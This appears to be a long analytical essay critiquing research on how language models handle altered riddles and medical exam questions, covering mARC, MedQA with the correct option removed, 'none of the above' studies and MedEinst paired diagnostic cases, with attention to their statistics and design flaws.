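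The human results don't settle the matter either. People looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, but this doesn't establish that readers normally take such questions at face value, because many participants probably didn't know the originals. The researchers discarded eight answers because the participant already knew the riddle, and people solved only half of the originals. Someone who has never heard of the horse called Sunday has no reason to suspect that "Monday" is a slip. Models should be compared with people who know the original by heart.

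Malek and colleagues retold 64 of their altered puzzles in new settings, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the retold versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar result for trivial counting questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes. On these, o3 did better once added distracting material made the paradox unrecognisable.

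Both results show that the models could often do the reasoning and that recognising the original puzzle interfered with it. But they fit equally well with the explanation that the models took the change for a slip, because a reader who doesn't recognise a puzzle can't suppose that someone has misquoted it.

The most direct test is to tell the model that the problem contains no mistake. Jang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tried three wordings of a note that the problem had no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. Accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, 38% and 36% with the three wordings. On a second set of altered problems, it rose from 31% to between 32% and 41%. The margins of error are roughly six to eight points, so even the largest gains are uncertain.

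If presumed slips caused most of the errors, the note should have removed most of them, but it didn't. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mathematical failures, since the model got only 73% of the original AIME problems right. A model that treats the question as mistaken may also treat the note that way. These problems were also more likely than most to look like mistakes, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o-mini to invent "completely unusual conditions" for them. Presumed slips probably explain part of the failure in mathematics, but the share may differ in medical ethics.

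A researcher could test whether models are correcting a supposed typo by rewording the consent in the transfusion case. "The parents consent" might be a slip for "the parents do not consent", but "The parents agreed to the transfusion this morning, signed the form and have asked when it will start" could not be. If models still recommend overriding the parents, they are not correcting a typo. If the errors disappear, the result is less clear, because the longer statement is also harder to overlook.

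Adding a note that the wording is deliberate, without mentioning consent, would help to show whether a model overlooked the parents' agreement or treated it as a mistake. (The note might also make the model read more carefully in general, as Luchins's warning did for some of his participants.) The researcher could then ask the model whether the parents had agreed and whether it had assumed a mistake. The first answer would be more useful, since a model's explanation of its earlier answer may be invented.

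The wording of the question also matters. Asking "How is this possible?" all but reveals that there is a trick, unlike asking "What should the team do next?" Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded 43 of their open-ended variations to narrow the possible answers. In one, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river was frozen, but the altered story takes place on a hot, rainy day. The reworded question asks whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald, instead of asking how the dog crossed. This makes the answer easier to mark, but it also gives the model a hint.

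Fascendini and colleagues asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for an answer that flagged a possible mistake in the question. A fairer test would allow such answers, and would score "as written, the parents have agreed, but please confirm" separately from a recommendation to override the parents. Silently correcting a supposed slip does no harm in a riddle, but a doctor who suspected a mistake in a record of parental consent would check with the parents before doing anything else.

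## Clinical questions written to make the usual response wrong

Kim and colleagues looked for the same weakness using 100 clinical questions rather than riddles. The set is called the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or mARC (M-ARC in the first version, from February 2025). The questions follow the multiple-choice format of the US medical licensing exam and cover a dozen specialties, from neurology to emergency medicine. In 53 of them, one option is to seek more information.

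Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out what the cue suggests. Others make a standard test or treatment look reasonable but omit something a doctor would need to know first. Others give a measurement near the cut-off at which doctors usually act, and a reason why that cut-off doesn't apply to the patient.

### The patient without a brain

The clearest example involves anencephaly, a birth defect in which much of the brain never forms. In Kim and colleagues' version, a 40-year-old on life support has an invented "Nobrain syndrome" and lacks a brain, a brainstem, eyes and limbs. He is lethargic and takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. A recording of his brain's electrical activity does not show the rhythm expected in healthy people. The correct answer is to obtain more of his medical history. The other options are a CT scan to look for bleeding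 in the skull, an MRI scan to look for a stroke, another recording, or plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin.

The same team, with one new member, later set out the reasoning formally. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, start from two facts and derive a third:

1. A brain bleed requires a brain: BrainBleed(x) → BrainPresent(x).
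2. A patient with anencephaly has no brain: Anencephaly(x) → ¬BrainPresent(x).
3. So a patient with anencephaly cannot have a brain bleed: Anencephaly(x) → ¬BrainBleed(x).

As a rule of thumb, a drowsy patient on blood thinners may have a brain bleed. Here a firm fact overrides that rule, so Shidara and colleagues treat choosing the CT scan as the Einstellung error.

GPT-4o wrongly chose plasma and vitamin K rather than the scan, explaining that the lethargy and the abnormal recording might mean a bleed and that scans could follow later. It made the same familiar inference but went a step further by choosing treatment, so counting only CT answers would have missed it. mARC scores count every wrong answer, so they don't show how often a model fell back on the usual response.

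The question also contradicts itself. Lethargy is a reduced level of alertness, so a person with no brain or brainstem can't be lethargic. A reader who takes "lethargic" as accurate has some reason to doubt that the brain is missing.

The blood-pressure question, in which o1 cited forehead cuffs that don't exist, has a similar problem. A four-year-old boy was born without a left arm and had his right arm amputated below the elbow a month ago. He arrives with broken legs after a car accident. His mouth is dry, and an experienced nurse has measured his blood pressure on the right arm at 55/30, which is dangerously low. The options are an electric shock to the heart, a second reading on the forehead, a cast for a broken arm, maintenance fluids through a drip, or discharge. The correct answer is the maintenance fluids.

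OpenAI's o1 chose the forehead, reasoning that the boy had no suitable limb for a cuff. But a cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which he still has, so the first blood pressure reading may well have been right. If it was, doctors would usually give fluid quickly rather than at a maintenance rate. Maintenance fluids are the best of the five options, and a test-taker can find that answer by eliminating the absurd ones.

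A third question is set on a space station. A man who has lived there all his life appears to be asleep. His blood pressure is normally about 90/60 but is now 75/59, and his pulse is 40. The correct answer is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Kim and colleagues present this as another case of the Einstellung effect. However, GPT-4o did take the unusual fact into account, correctly noting that the man's normal pressure was low and that this reading was lower still. Its error was to treat the low pressure before checking whether he would wake.

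### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues tested models current around the end of 2024. Each model answered the questions 15 times, with a prompt that included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Five physicians (three in internal medicine, one paediatrician and one neurologist) took the test online. They had two hours, or 72 seconds per question.

In a paper from January 2026, Shidara and colleagues gave the same questions to newer models set to their highest reasoning level and compared the results with the same physician average.

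| Model or group | Tested by | Reasoning model | Average score | Compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kim and colleagues | Yes | 52% | Significantly lower |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kim and colleagues | No | 50% | Significantly lower |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Kim and colleagues | No | 50% | Significantly lower |
| o1 | Kim and colleagues | Yes | 48% | Significantly lower |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Shidara and colleagues | Yes | 75% | No significant difference |
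| Five physicians | Both papers | – | 66% | – |

The other models in the first paper did worse than these four, and several scored at or below 20%, roughly the result of guessing. Larger models generally did better within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families. Medalpaca and two Meditron3 models, all adapted for medicine, scored close to zero because their reasoning strayed from the question. Their scores are weak evidence about fixation, since random guessing would have done better.

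In the second paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast also did not differ significantly from the physicians. Shidara and colleagues describe the strongest models as performing at the human level, which may be true, but five physicians are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' average runs from 55% to 75%, so even Claude's nine-point lead was not significant. Five other doctors, or the same five with more time, might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

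Claude's own interval, 74% to 76%, looks much more precise because it measures only how much the score varied when the model repeatedly answered the same 100 questions. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the score could easily be eight points higher or lower.

Kim and colleagues also examined whether users could detect a model's errors by checking how consistent its answers were. They treated agreement among the 15 answers as a measure of confidence, so a model that gave the same answer every time counted as fully confident. By this measure, even the best models in the first paper were overconfident, and smaller models were worse. Shidara and colleagues found that the confidence of newer reasoning models generally matched their accuracy more closely, but some overconfidence remained. A hospital that asked a model the same question several times would therefore catch some errors but miss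 those that the model repeated.

### The questions most physicians missed

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer. Both papers analyse these questions separately from the rest. In both, a model counts as "confidently correct" on a question if it was right in at least 11 of 15 attempts, "confidently incorrect" if it was right in four or fewer, and indeterminate otherwise.

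| Model | Confidently correct | Confidently incorrect | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (first paper) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (second paper) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The five best models in the second paper were confidently correct on 55% to 70% of these questions. Shidara and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models can avoid the Einstellung effect "in cases where humans are most susceptible".

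But physicians may not have found these 20 questions unusually difficult. On 17 of them, three physicians answered wrong and two answered right, so one more correct answer would have taken the question off the list. If all the questions were equally hard and each of five physicians had a 66% chance of getting any one right, a majority would, by chance, miss about 22 questions out of 100, and the five would average about 35% on those 22. A majority of the real physicians missed 20, and the five averaged 36% on them.

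So the 20 questions could be largely a product of chance. Choosing questions that physicians got wrong also guarantees that the physicians score badly on them, while a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs will score about the same as usual, as DeepSeek-R1 did (51% on these questions and 52% overall). A fair comparison would also test how the physicians did on the questions the model missed.

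Even if the 20 questions are harder for people, the papers don't show that fixation is the reason. The physicians had little time, and a wrong answer could reflect a misreading, a disagreement with the answer key or a gap in knowledge. There was also no control group like Luchins's.

The label "confidently incorrect" is misleading too, because it means that the model was rarely right, not that it kept giving the same wrong answer. A model that guessed at random among five options would be right about three times in 15 and would get this label on roughly 84% of questions.

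This weakens Kim and colleagues' defence of their questions. They argue that flawed questions would have pushed both people and models towards indeterminate results, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was usually clearly right or clearly wrong. That might hold for ambiguous questions, but if the answer key were wrong, a good model would give the better answer every time and be marked confidently incorrect. Kim and colleagues also reviewed the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed, and found no systematic design flaws. This check is more convincing than the statistical argument, though it would be stronger if someone outside the team had done it.

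The researchers also read the model's explanations for the nine questions on which it beat the physicians. The model appeared to have followed the stated facts and ruled out impossible options, as the questions require.

### Guessing, published answers and strange patients

A model might do well on mARC simply by favoring the option to seek more information, which appears in 53 of the 100 questions. If that option were always correct, a test-taker who chose it every time and got one in five of the other questions right by guessing would score about 62%, better than any model in the first paper and close to the physicians. If it were correct only half the time, the score would be about 36%. Anyone with the answer key can count how often the option is correct, and future tests should report those 53 questions separately from the other 47.

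The distinction matters when comparing old models with new ones. A developer might train a model to request context before giving medical advice, which is often sensible. The model would then score higher on mARC even if it failed to detect that the patient had no brain.

The questions were also public before the second test. The February 2025 version of the paper linked to the full set and printed three questions with their correct answers. A copy on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, is named *M-ARC* and includes the answer key. Shidara and colleagues illustrate the progress of newer models with the missing brain and the forehead reading, which are both among the three questions printed in the original paper. A model trained on that paper could have learned the right answers and an explanation of why earlier models got the questions wrong.

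There is no direct evidence that this happened. Claude 4.1 Opus still missed a quarter of the questions, so it can't have memorized the whole answer key. Researchers could investigate with Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test or, better still, write new questions and keep them private.

Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet patients like the ones in their questions. They say they want to find weaknesses in models, not to predict how well a model would do in a clinic. Strange patients suit this purpose because no textbook contains the answer. But the objection to altered riddles can also be raised here, that a model may take an odd detail for a mistake.

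More ordinary cases could test the same logic. For example, pain in the lower right abdomen suggests appendicitis, but a patient who has had their appendix removed almost certainly has something else. That question pairs naturally with an unaltered version in which the patient still has an appendix, whereas mARC has no such pairs.

Matched pairs would expose a model that always asks for more information. The base case for the anencephaly question would be a lethargic patient on warfarin who does not have anencephaly, for whom a CT scan would be the right choice. A model that asked for more history in both cases would get the altered one right and the base case wrong.

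### Why the scores rose

The two papers used the same questions and much the same method, and the best score rose from 52% to 75% in about a year of model development. Kim and colleagues had suggested that the failures might come from limits in how developers build and train language models. The newer models also learn by predicting text, so this kind of training does not have to produce as many errors on these questions as the first paper found.

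Shidara and colleagues credit better reasoning for the improvement, but the results in the first paper give little support to the idea that reasoning alone was enough. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason, and R1 scored only two points higher than V3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, did slightly better than o1. The newer models differ from these in many ways besides reasoning, including their training data and possibly their exposure to the questions.

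*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) offers a later and cleaner comparison because it included OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. mARC was one of its 30 medical benchmarks. More effort improved the results on nearly all the benchmarks that could be scored automatically, and mARC was not one of the two exceptions the paper names. This suggests that reasoning accounts for some of the gain on mARC, but doesn't show how much.

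Across all 61 models and 71 configurations, the average score was 36.8% on mARC and 78.4% on MedQA. Many of the models were small, so this mARC average is consistent with Claude's 75%. The gap of about 42 points suggests that knowing ordinary exam material isn't enough for mARC. But a low score alone doesn't show fixation, since the same models averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of very difficult specialist questions.

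Warner and colleagues also found that some scores depended on the order of the answer options. When they shuffled the options in mARC, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points, compared with two points when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the difference was five points with shuffling and three without. An 11-point difference is larger than Claude's lead over the physicians, so a single run in one fixed order is a poor basis for ranking models.

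The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Current models may do even better on mARC, though they have also had more opportunity to train on its answers. Good results on mARC may not carry over to more ordinary patients. In the same month as the second paper, Chen and colleagues reported that leading models remained highly vulnerable when one finding changed the diagnosis.

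## Exam questions with the correct option removed

Bedi and colleagues changed only the answer options, so each altered question could be compared with its original, which isn't possible with the mARC questions. In March and April 2025, they gave six models both versions of the 68 MedQA questions that had passed the clinician's review and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original right | Altered right | Drop in points | Published 95% interval |
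|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63 of 68) | 83.82% (57) | 8.82 | 2.70 to 18.92 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65) | 79.41% (54) | 16.18 | 10.81 to 29.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% (60) | 61.76% (42) | 26.47 | 17.57 to 39.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% (63) | 58.82% (40) | 33.82 | 24.32 to 47.30 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% (58) | 48.53% (33) | 36.76 | 28.38 to 51.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% (55) | 42.65% (29) | 38.24 | 27.03 to 51.35 |

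Every model did worse on the altered questions, and the scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least. These figures come from the paper's table. In the running text, Bedi and colleagues mistakenly report Gemini's drop as Claude's, GPT-4o's as Gemini's, and Claude's as GPT-4o's. Subtracting the scores shows that the table is right.

The intervals also have a problem, as they most likely come from an earlier set of 74 questions. Bedi and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, which means randomly redrawing the questions many times and recording the drop each time. With 68 questions, every recorded drop would be a whole number of sixty-eighths. But all twelve published limits are whole numbers of seventy-fourths (2.70% is 2/74, and 18.92% is 14/74), and each interval is centred above the drop it belongs to. There seems to be no published correction.

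This hardly matters for most of the models, because their drops are so large. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which had a net loss of only six questions. Bedi and colleagues report a significant decline for this model, but that could depend on whether it also got right any questions it had previously failed. If it lost six questions and gained none, the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives p = 0.03. If it lost seven and gained one, p = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

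### What a missing option tests

Removing the correct option from an exam question leaves the patient unchanged. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes an example from Bedi and colleagues in which a newborn's foot turns inward and the right response is to reassure the parents. The baby still needs no treatment when "Reassurance" is no longer on the list. So a model that fails has lost an option it could recognise, rather than overlooked a changed finding, as it might in a paired case where one finding changes the diagnosis.

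Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had proposed the technique six months earlier. Their idea was that "none of the other answers" has no connection in wording or meaning with the question, so a model can't find it by association and has to reject each of the other options. They applied it to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 from a Spanish university-entrance exam that nobody had published. On average, accuracy fell by 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. (These are relative falls, in which going from 80% to 40% counts as 50%, so they look bigger than the drops in the table above.)

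Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger fall on the public questions as a sign that models had memorised some of them. They may be right, but the two exams also differ in subject and level, which could also explain the difference. As further evidence of memorisation, they say that scores fell more in the questions' original language, but their own averages show larger falls in translation. MMLU scores fell by 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, while scores on the Spanish exam fell by 49.8% in the original and 50.2% in English.

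*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that memorised questions caused the drop in scores. The researchers made the same kind of change to Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 88.99% to 56.97% on the English version of the final medical exam. To estimate the models' earlier exposure to the questions, they gave six models a quiz that asked them to pick the original wording of a question from among near-copies. Estimated exposure was low, and it was no lower for the 2026 exam, which they considered too recent to have leaked, than for the 2015 and 2020 exams.

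There is strong evidence, though, that a model can depend on visible options without having seen the particular question before. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the options, the average score of their twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of how models revise diagnoses, found a similar drop on one set of skin cases, where seven models averaged 79.7% with options and 44.3% without. Neither test has a "none" option, so a tendency to avoid that option can't explain these drops.

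People also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one, and open answers are harder to mark. Lasik and colleagues used a model to mark the open answers and compared its marks with those of physicians. Agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so part of any drop in scores on open questions could be marking error.

### Reluctance to choose "none"

Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "None of the above" is common in exams but rarely correct. A model that has learned this from its training data will avoid the option, no matter how well it understands the question.

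Some models avoided the correct option on the altered questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 66% of the original MMLU questions right and 9% of the altered ones. Most questions had four options, so a model that couldn't recall the answer and guessed would have scored about 25%.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the control that Bedi and colleagues left out. They tested 28 models on MMLU questions, replacing either the correct option or a wrong one with "None of the above". Scores fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the correct option but stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong one, so the mere presence of an unusual option didn't confuse the models.

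Tam and colleagues also varied the wording of the correct option. Llama 8B chose it 32.3% of the time when it was "None of the above" and 13.4% of the time when it was "Answer not found". The two phrases mean the same thing here, so a model that had ruled out the other three options should choose the correct one under either wording.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on its own sample answers to questions where "none" was sometimes the right answer. With the more effective of two training methods, its accuracy on questions where "none" was right doubled, from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% before, 63.6% after), so it had probably not learned many new facts. But it also began to choose "none" too often, and its accuracy where "none" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Averaged over questions where "none" was right and where it was wrong, accuracy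 rose by about ten percentage points. Some of the original failure therefore came from the model's habitual treatment of the "none" option, which a little training could change.

A model can also have the opposite habit of choosing "none" too often. A test in which "none" is always right rewards this habit and can't distinguish it from careful reasoning. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33% to 61% on the Polish-language version of the final medical exam when "none" became the right answer, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to an excessive preference for that option. On the English version, the same model fell from 63% to 20%.

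Models' reluctance to choose "none of the above" depends heavily on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists from which every correct choice was missing. When the remaining choices were random, the models correctly picked "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists. When the remaining choices were plausible wrong ones from European human-rights cases, they did so for only 7% to 37%. This fits a suggestion in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) that models compare the options with one another and choose whichever looks least wrong. If so, a tempting wrong answer beats "none of the above" because the model never checks whether that answer is good enough.

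How a model is allowed to answer may matter as much. Three models that are not reasoning models appear both in the table by Bedi and colleagues and in the results of either Sánchez Salido and colleagues or Lasik and colleagues:

| Model | Test | Asked to reason in writing | Original right | Altered right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sánchez Salido and colleagues (MMLU, English) | No | 86% | 40% |
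| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bedi and colleagues | Yes | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Sánchez Salido and colleagues (MMLU, English) | No | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Bedi and colleagues | Yes | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lasik and colleagues (final medical exam, English) | No | 83% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | Yes | 81% | 43% |

Each model's two scores on the original questions differ by at most two points, but its two scores on the altered questions differ by 9 to 29 points. Llama did far better when it could reason first. When Lasik and colleagues restricted it to naming an option, it scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Claude also did better with written reasoning, but GPT-4o did worse, so which of the two scores higher depends on the test. The questions and the wording of "none" also differ between studies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.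 Still, the size of the drop seems to be a poor measure of any fixed ability in a model.

Reasoning helped unevenly on altered riddles, but it might help here because a model that works out the answer before it looks at the options will notice that its answer is missing. Tam and colleagues found much smaller drops in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. They offer the same explanation, that a calculation produces a definite result to look for, whereas answering an ethics question requires weighing the options against each other.

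### The best of what is left

Some questions become unsuitable when the correct option is removed. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo", the stage just before, looks close enough to pick. They screened out questions whose options form a sequence like this.

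Medical exams have a similar difficulty because they often ask for the "most appropriate" next step, which invites a comparison among the options listed. If the ideal step is missing, a sensible reader may choose the best of the rest, as a doctor does when the ideal drug is unavailable. The clinician who checked the questions for Bedi and colleagues rejected 32 of the 100, which presumably removed many such cases. But only one clinician checked them, and if a second had thought the answer debatable in six more, those six could account for DeepSeek-R1's entire drop.

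People also find these questions harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of such tests, reports that virtually all published studies have found this. Tam and colleagues cite work by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, a drop between those of o3-mini and Claude. The comparison is loose because the students answered different questions, but their lower score doesn't show that they had never understood their subject. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, but most students wouldn't meet that standard either.

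Students who choose "none" may have a wrong answer in mind. A model whose answer was a cast for the newborn's foot would choose "none" if no cast were listed, and get the mark. *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, a classroom study from the University of Waterloo, suggests asking students to write in the missing answer for a bonus. This would also work well for language models. A model that chooses "none" and writes "reassurance" has solved the case. If a model picks a listed treatment but writes "reassurance" when asked without options, it has the knowledge but was misled by the list.

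### Irrelevant details

Adding irrelevant facts is a useful comparison because it changes neither the diagnosis nor the answer format. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, took 512 MedQA cases, removed the options and asked for a diagnosis. They then scattered ten everyday sentences about the patient's hobbies, neighbours or holiday plans through each case. A clinician checked 51 of the cases and found no additions that should affect the diagnosis.

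Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop among nine models, at 9.4 points. The strongest models barely changed, with gpt-oss-120b going from 80.9% to 79.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 72.6% to 70.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When Cai and colleagues replaced the ten sentences with blank space of the same length, Llama's score didn't fall, so the content of the sentences caused the drop rather than the extra length.

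In one case, a man develops kidney failure and a purplish pattern on his feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. The cause is cholesterol crystals that the procedure released into his bloodstream. The added sentences mention that he recently had granite countertops installed. Because granite contains silica, Llama diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, "due to silica exposure". Silica dust can harm people who cut stone, but this man had only chosen his countertops. The larger gpt-oss-120b described the countertops as irrelevant in its reasoning and got the diagnosis right.

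Llama gave an unusual detail too much weight and moved away from the textbook diagnosis. This is nearly the reverse of the error in an altered case, where a model gives such a detail too little weight. Training a model to take every odd fact seriously could produce more errors like Llama's. The results also make it less likely that strong models fail altered questions simply because any edit disrupts their answers, although small models often do seem that fragile.

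### Repeated pressure

The tests above each make one fixed change and count the wrong answers. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect from an adaptive test. They gave 16 models MedQA questions and, for each model, selected 100 that it had answered correctly. An automated system then altered each question over up to five rounds, using the model's replies to choose the next change. The median model got 94% of these questions wrong after the changes. The most robust model, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

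Those percentages measure something different from the drops in the first table. A single edit measures how often a model fails a particular change, while an adaptive audit measures how often a determined opponent can find at least one change that works. A moderate failure rate per round can therefore produce a high overall rate. If a model fails 43% of the time in each round and the rounds are independent, it survives all five about 6% of the time (0.57⁵), so it fails 94% of the time overall. By the same calculation, o4-mini's 69% corresponds to about 21% per round. The rounds weren't really independent, because the system learned from each reply, and most models failed within three rounds, so the true rates per round were probably higher.

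Before the main audit in the same paper, Pan and colleagues made one small, fixed change to the instructions, and the median score fell only from 86% to 80%.

Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on fixed tests may reflect superficial memorisation. Their audit can't establish that, since a model that understood the medicine might still answer wrongly under sustained pressure. They also kept only questions that a model had answered correctly the first time. Some of those answers must have been lucky, and the model would get some of those questions wrong if asked again. Asking the models the same questions five times without changes would show how much of the 94% comes from lucky first answers.

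## Paired patient cases in which one finding changes the diagnosis

Two benchmarks from 2026 change the patient's illness, unlike tests that only remove an answer option or add trivial details. Chen and colleagues released MedEinst in January and published it in July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. MamaBench, which also came out in July, has far fewer cases, but clinicians wrote all of them.

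### How MedEinst turns one diagnosis into another

MedEinst starts from DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million simulated patients. According to *CLIMB* (2026), they cover 49 diseases associated with coughs, sore throats or breathing difficulties. *DDXPlus* (2022) explains that the developers drew on medical papers and doctors' experience to model how each disease usually presents. A rule-based program then lists the possible diagnoses for each patient. Chen and colleagues built their pairs from these records in four steps:

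1. They kept a patient only if the probabilities of the true disease and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%.
2. A language model turned the patient's record into a first-person account, which became the base case.
3. A model picked the one phrase that best separated the true disease from its rival. It replaced this with a finding of similar weight from the rival's list of typical features, and left the rest of the account alone.
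4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case, and the pair survived if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

This produced 5,383 pairs. The researchers made another 10,689 from the training portion of DDXPlus for developers to use.

The 22-year-old with chest pain appears in pair 100473. Even after the second step, his account is a list of short statements, some oddly worded ("heartbreaking" is one description of the pain). In both versions, the pain scores 6 out of 10, came on very quickly and gets worse when he breathes in. His heart is beating fast, his oxygen is low, he smokes, he has a family history of collapsed lung, and he hasn't left the country in the past four weeks. The versions differ in only one line, where "I have had a spontaneous pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becomes "I have had a deep vein thrombosis (DVT)".

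The patient's symptoms fit either diagnosis, so diagnosing the altered case correctly depends on giving his own history more weight than his family's. In the worked example, the model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

### What the models answered

Chen and colleagues tested ten general models, five medical models and two systems in which several copies of a model exchange messages. The table shows some of their results, converted to outcomes per 100 base cases that each model solved.

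| Model | Base accuracy | Altered case right | Familiar answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 16 | 66 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21 | 37 | 42 |

Every model tested got fewer than a third of these altered cases right, and nearly all the models gave the familiar answer more often than any other. Lingshu-7B has the lowest Bias Trap Rate in the table, but only because it gave so many wrong answers other than the familiar one.

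It is less clear which diseases caused the most difficulty. The paper's main text highlights pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions such as flu and anxiety. The appendix lists pneumonia and pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Results for influenza varied widely between models. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that models learned from their training data, but their examples seem to show two different errors: models keep diagnosing a common disease, pneumonia, when it is no longer correct, and miss a less common one, embolism. Error rates for each combination of base and altered diagnosis would show which error happens more often.

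They also sorted the reasoning errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three types, and discuss the figures for GPT-5. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive finding. In 43% it mentioned the finding but did not analyse it enough, and in 22% it explained the finding away to keep the familiar diagnosis. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the finding, but they are probably shares of all the errors, because it takes all three figures to add up to about 100%. If so, when GPT-5 did mention the finding, about two-thirds of its errors involved too little analysis and one-third rationalisation.

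GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, and human experts checked a subset. If the figures are roughly right, telling GPT-5 to read more carefully would address only about a third of its errors, because it had already written down the decisive finding in the other cases.

### Near ties and the answer key

GPT-5's base accuracy of 54% is surprisingly low for simulated patients with common diseases. General models scored between 81% and 95% on ordinary DDXPlus cases in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), where they could ask the patient questions. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, gave the medical model Llama3-Med42-8B a list of 2 to 20 possible diagnoses, and it scored 73.4%. The same model scored 6.5% on MedEinst's base cases.

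Some of this gap must come from the way the models had to answer. The rest probably comes from the first construction step, which kept only patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely. If the program's probabilities are sound, even a perfect diagnostician would get at most about half of these base cases right. Such close probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a base case as a typical presentation that favours the correct answer.

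The near tie in the base case makes the altered diagnosis more secure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a past collapsed lung makes another collapse four times as likely relative to an embolism, and a past clot makes an embolism four times as likely relative to a collapse. If the two diagnoses are equally likely in the base case, removing the past collapse shifts the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of an embolism, and adding the past clot raises them to 16 to 1. Any finding that separates the two diseases works the same way. The altered cases should therefore be easier than the base cases, which makes the models' poor results on them more worrying.

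But the near tie also makes a Bias Trap Rate of 50% less remarkable than it sounds. A program that always identified the right two diseases and then picked one at random would score 50% on the base cases and have a Bias Trap Rate of 50%. Its robust accuracy would be 25%, well above GPT-5's 15.78%. GPT-5 scored lower because it chose the familiar answer almost twice as often as the new one.

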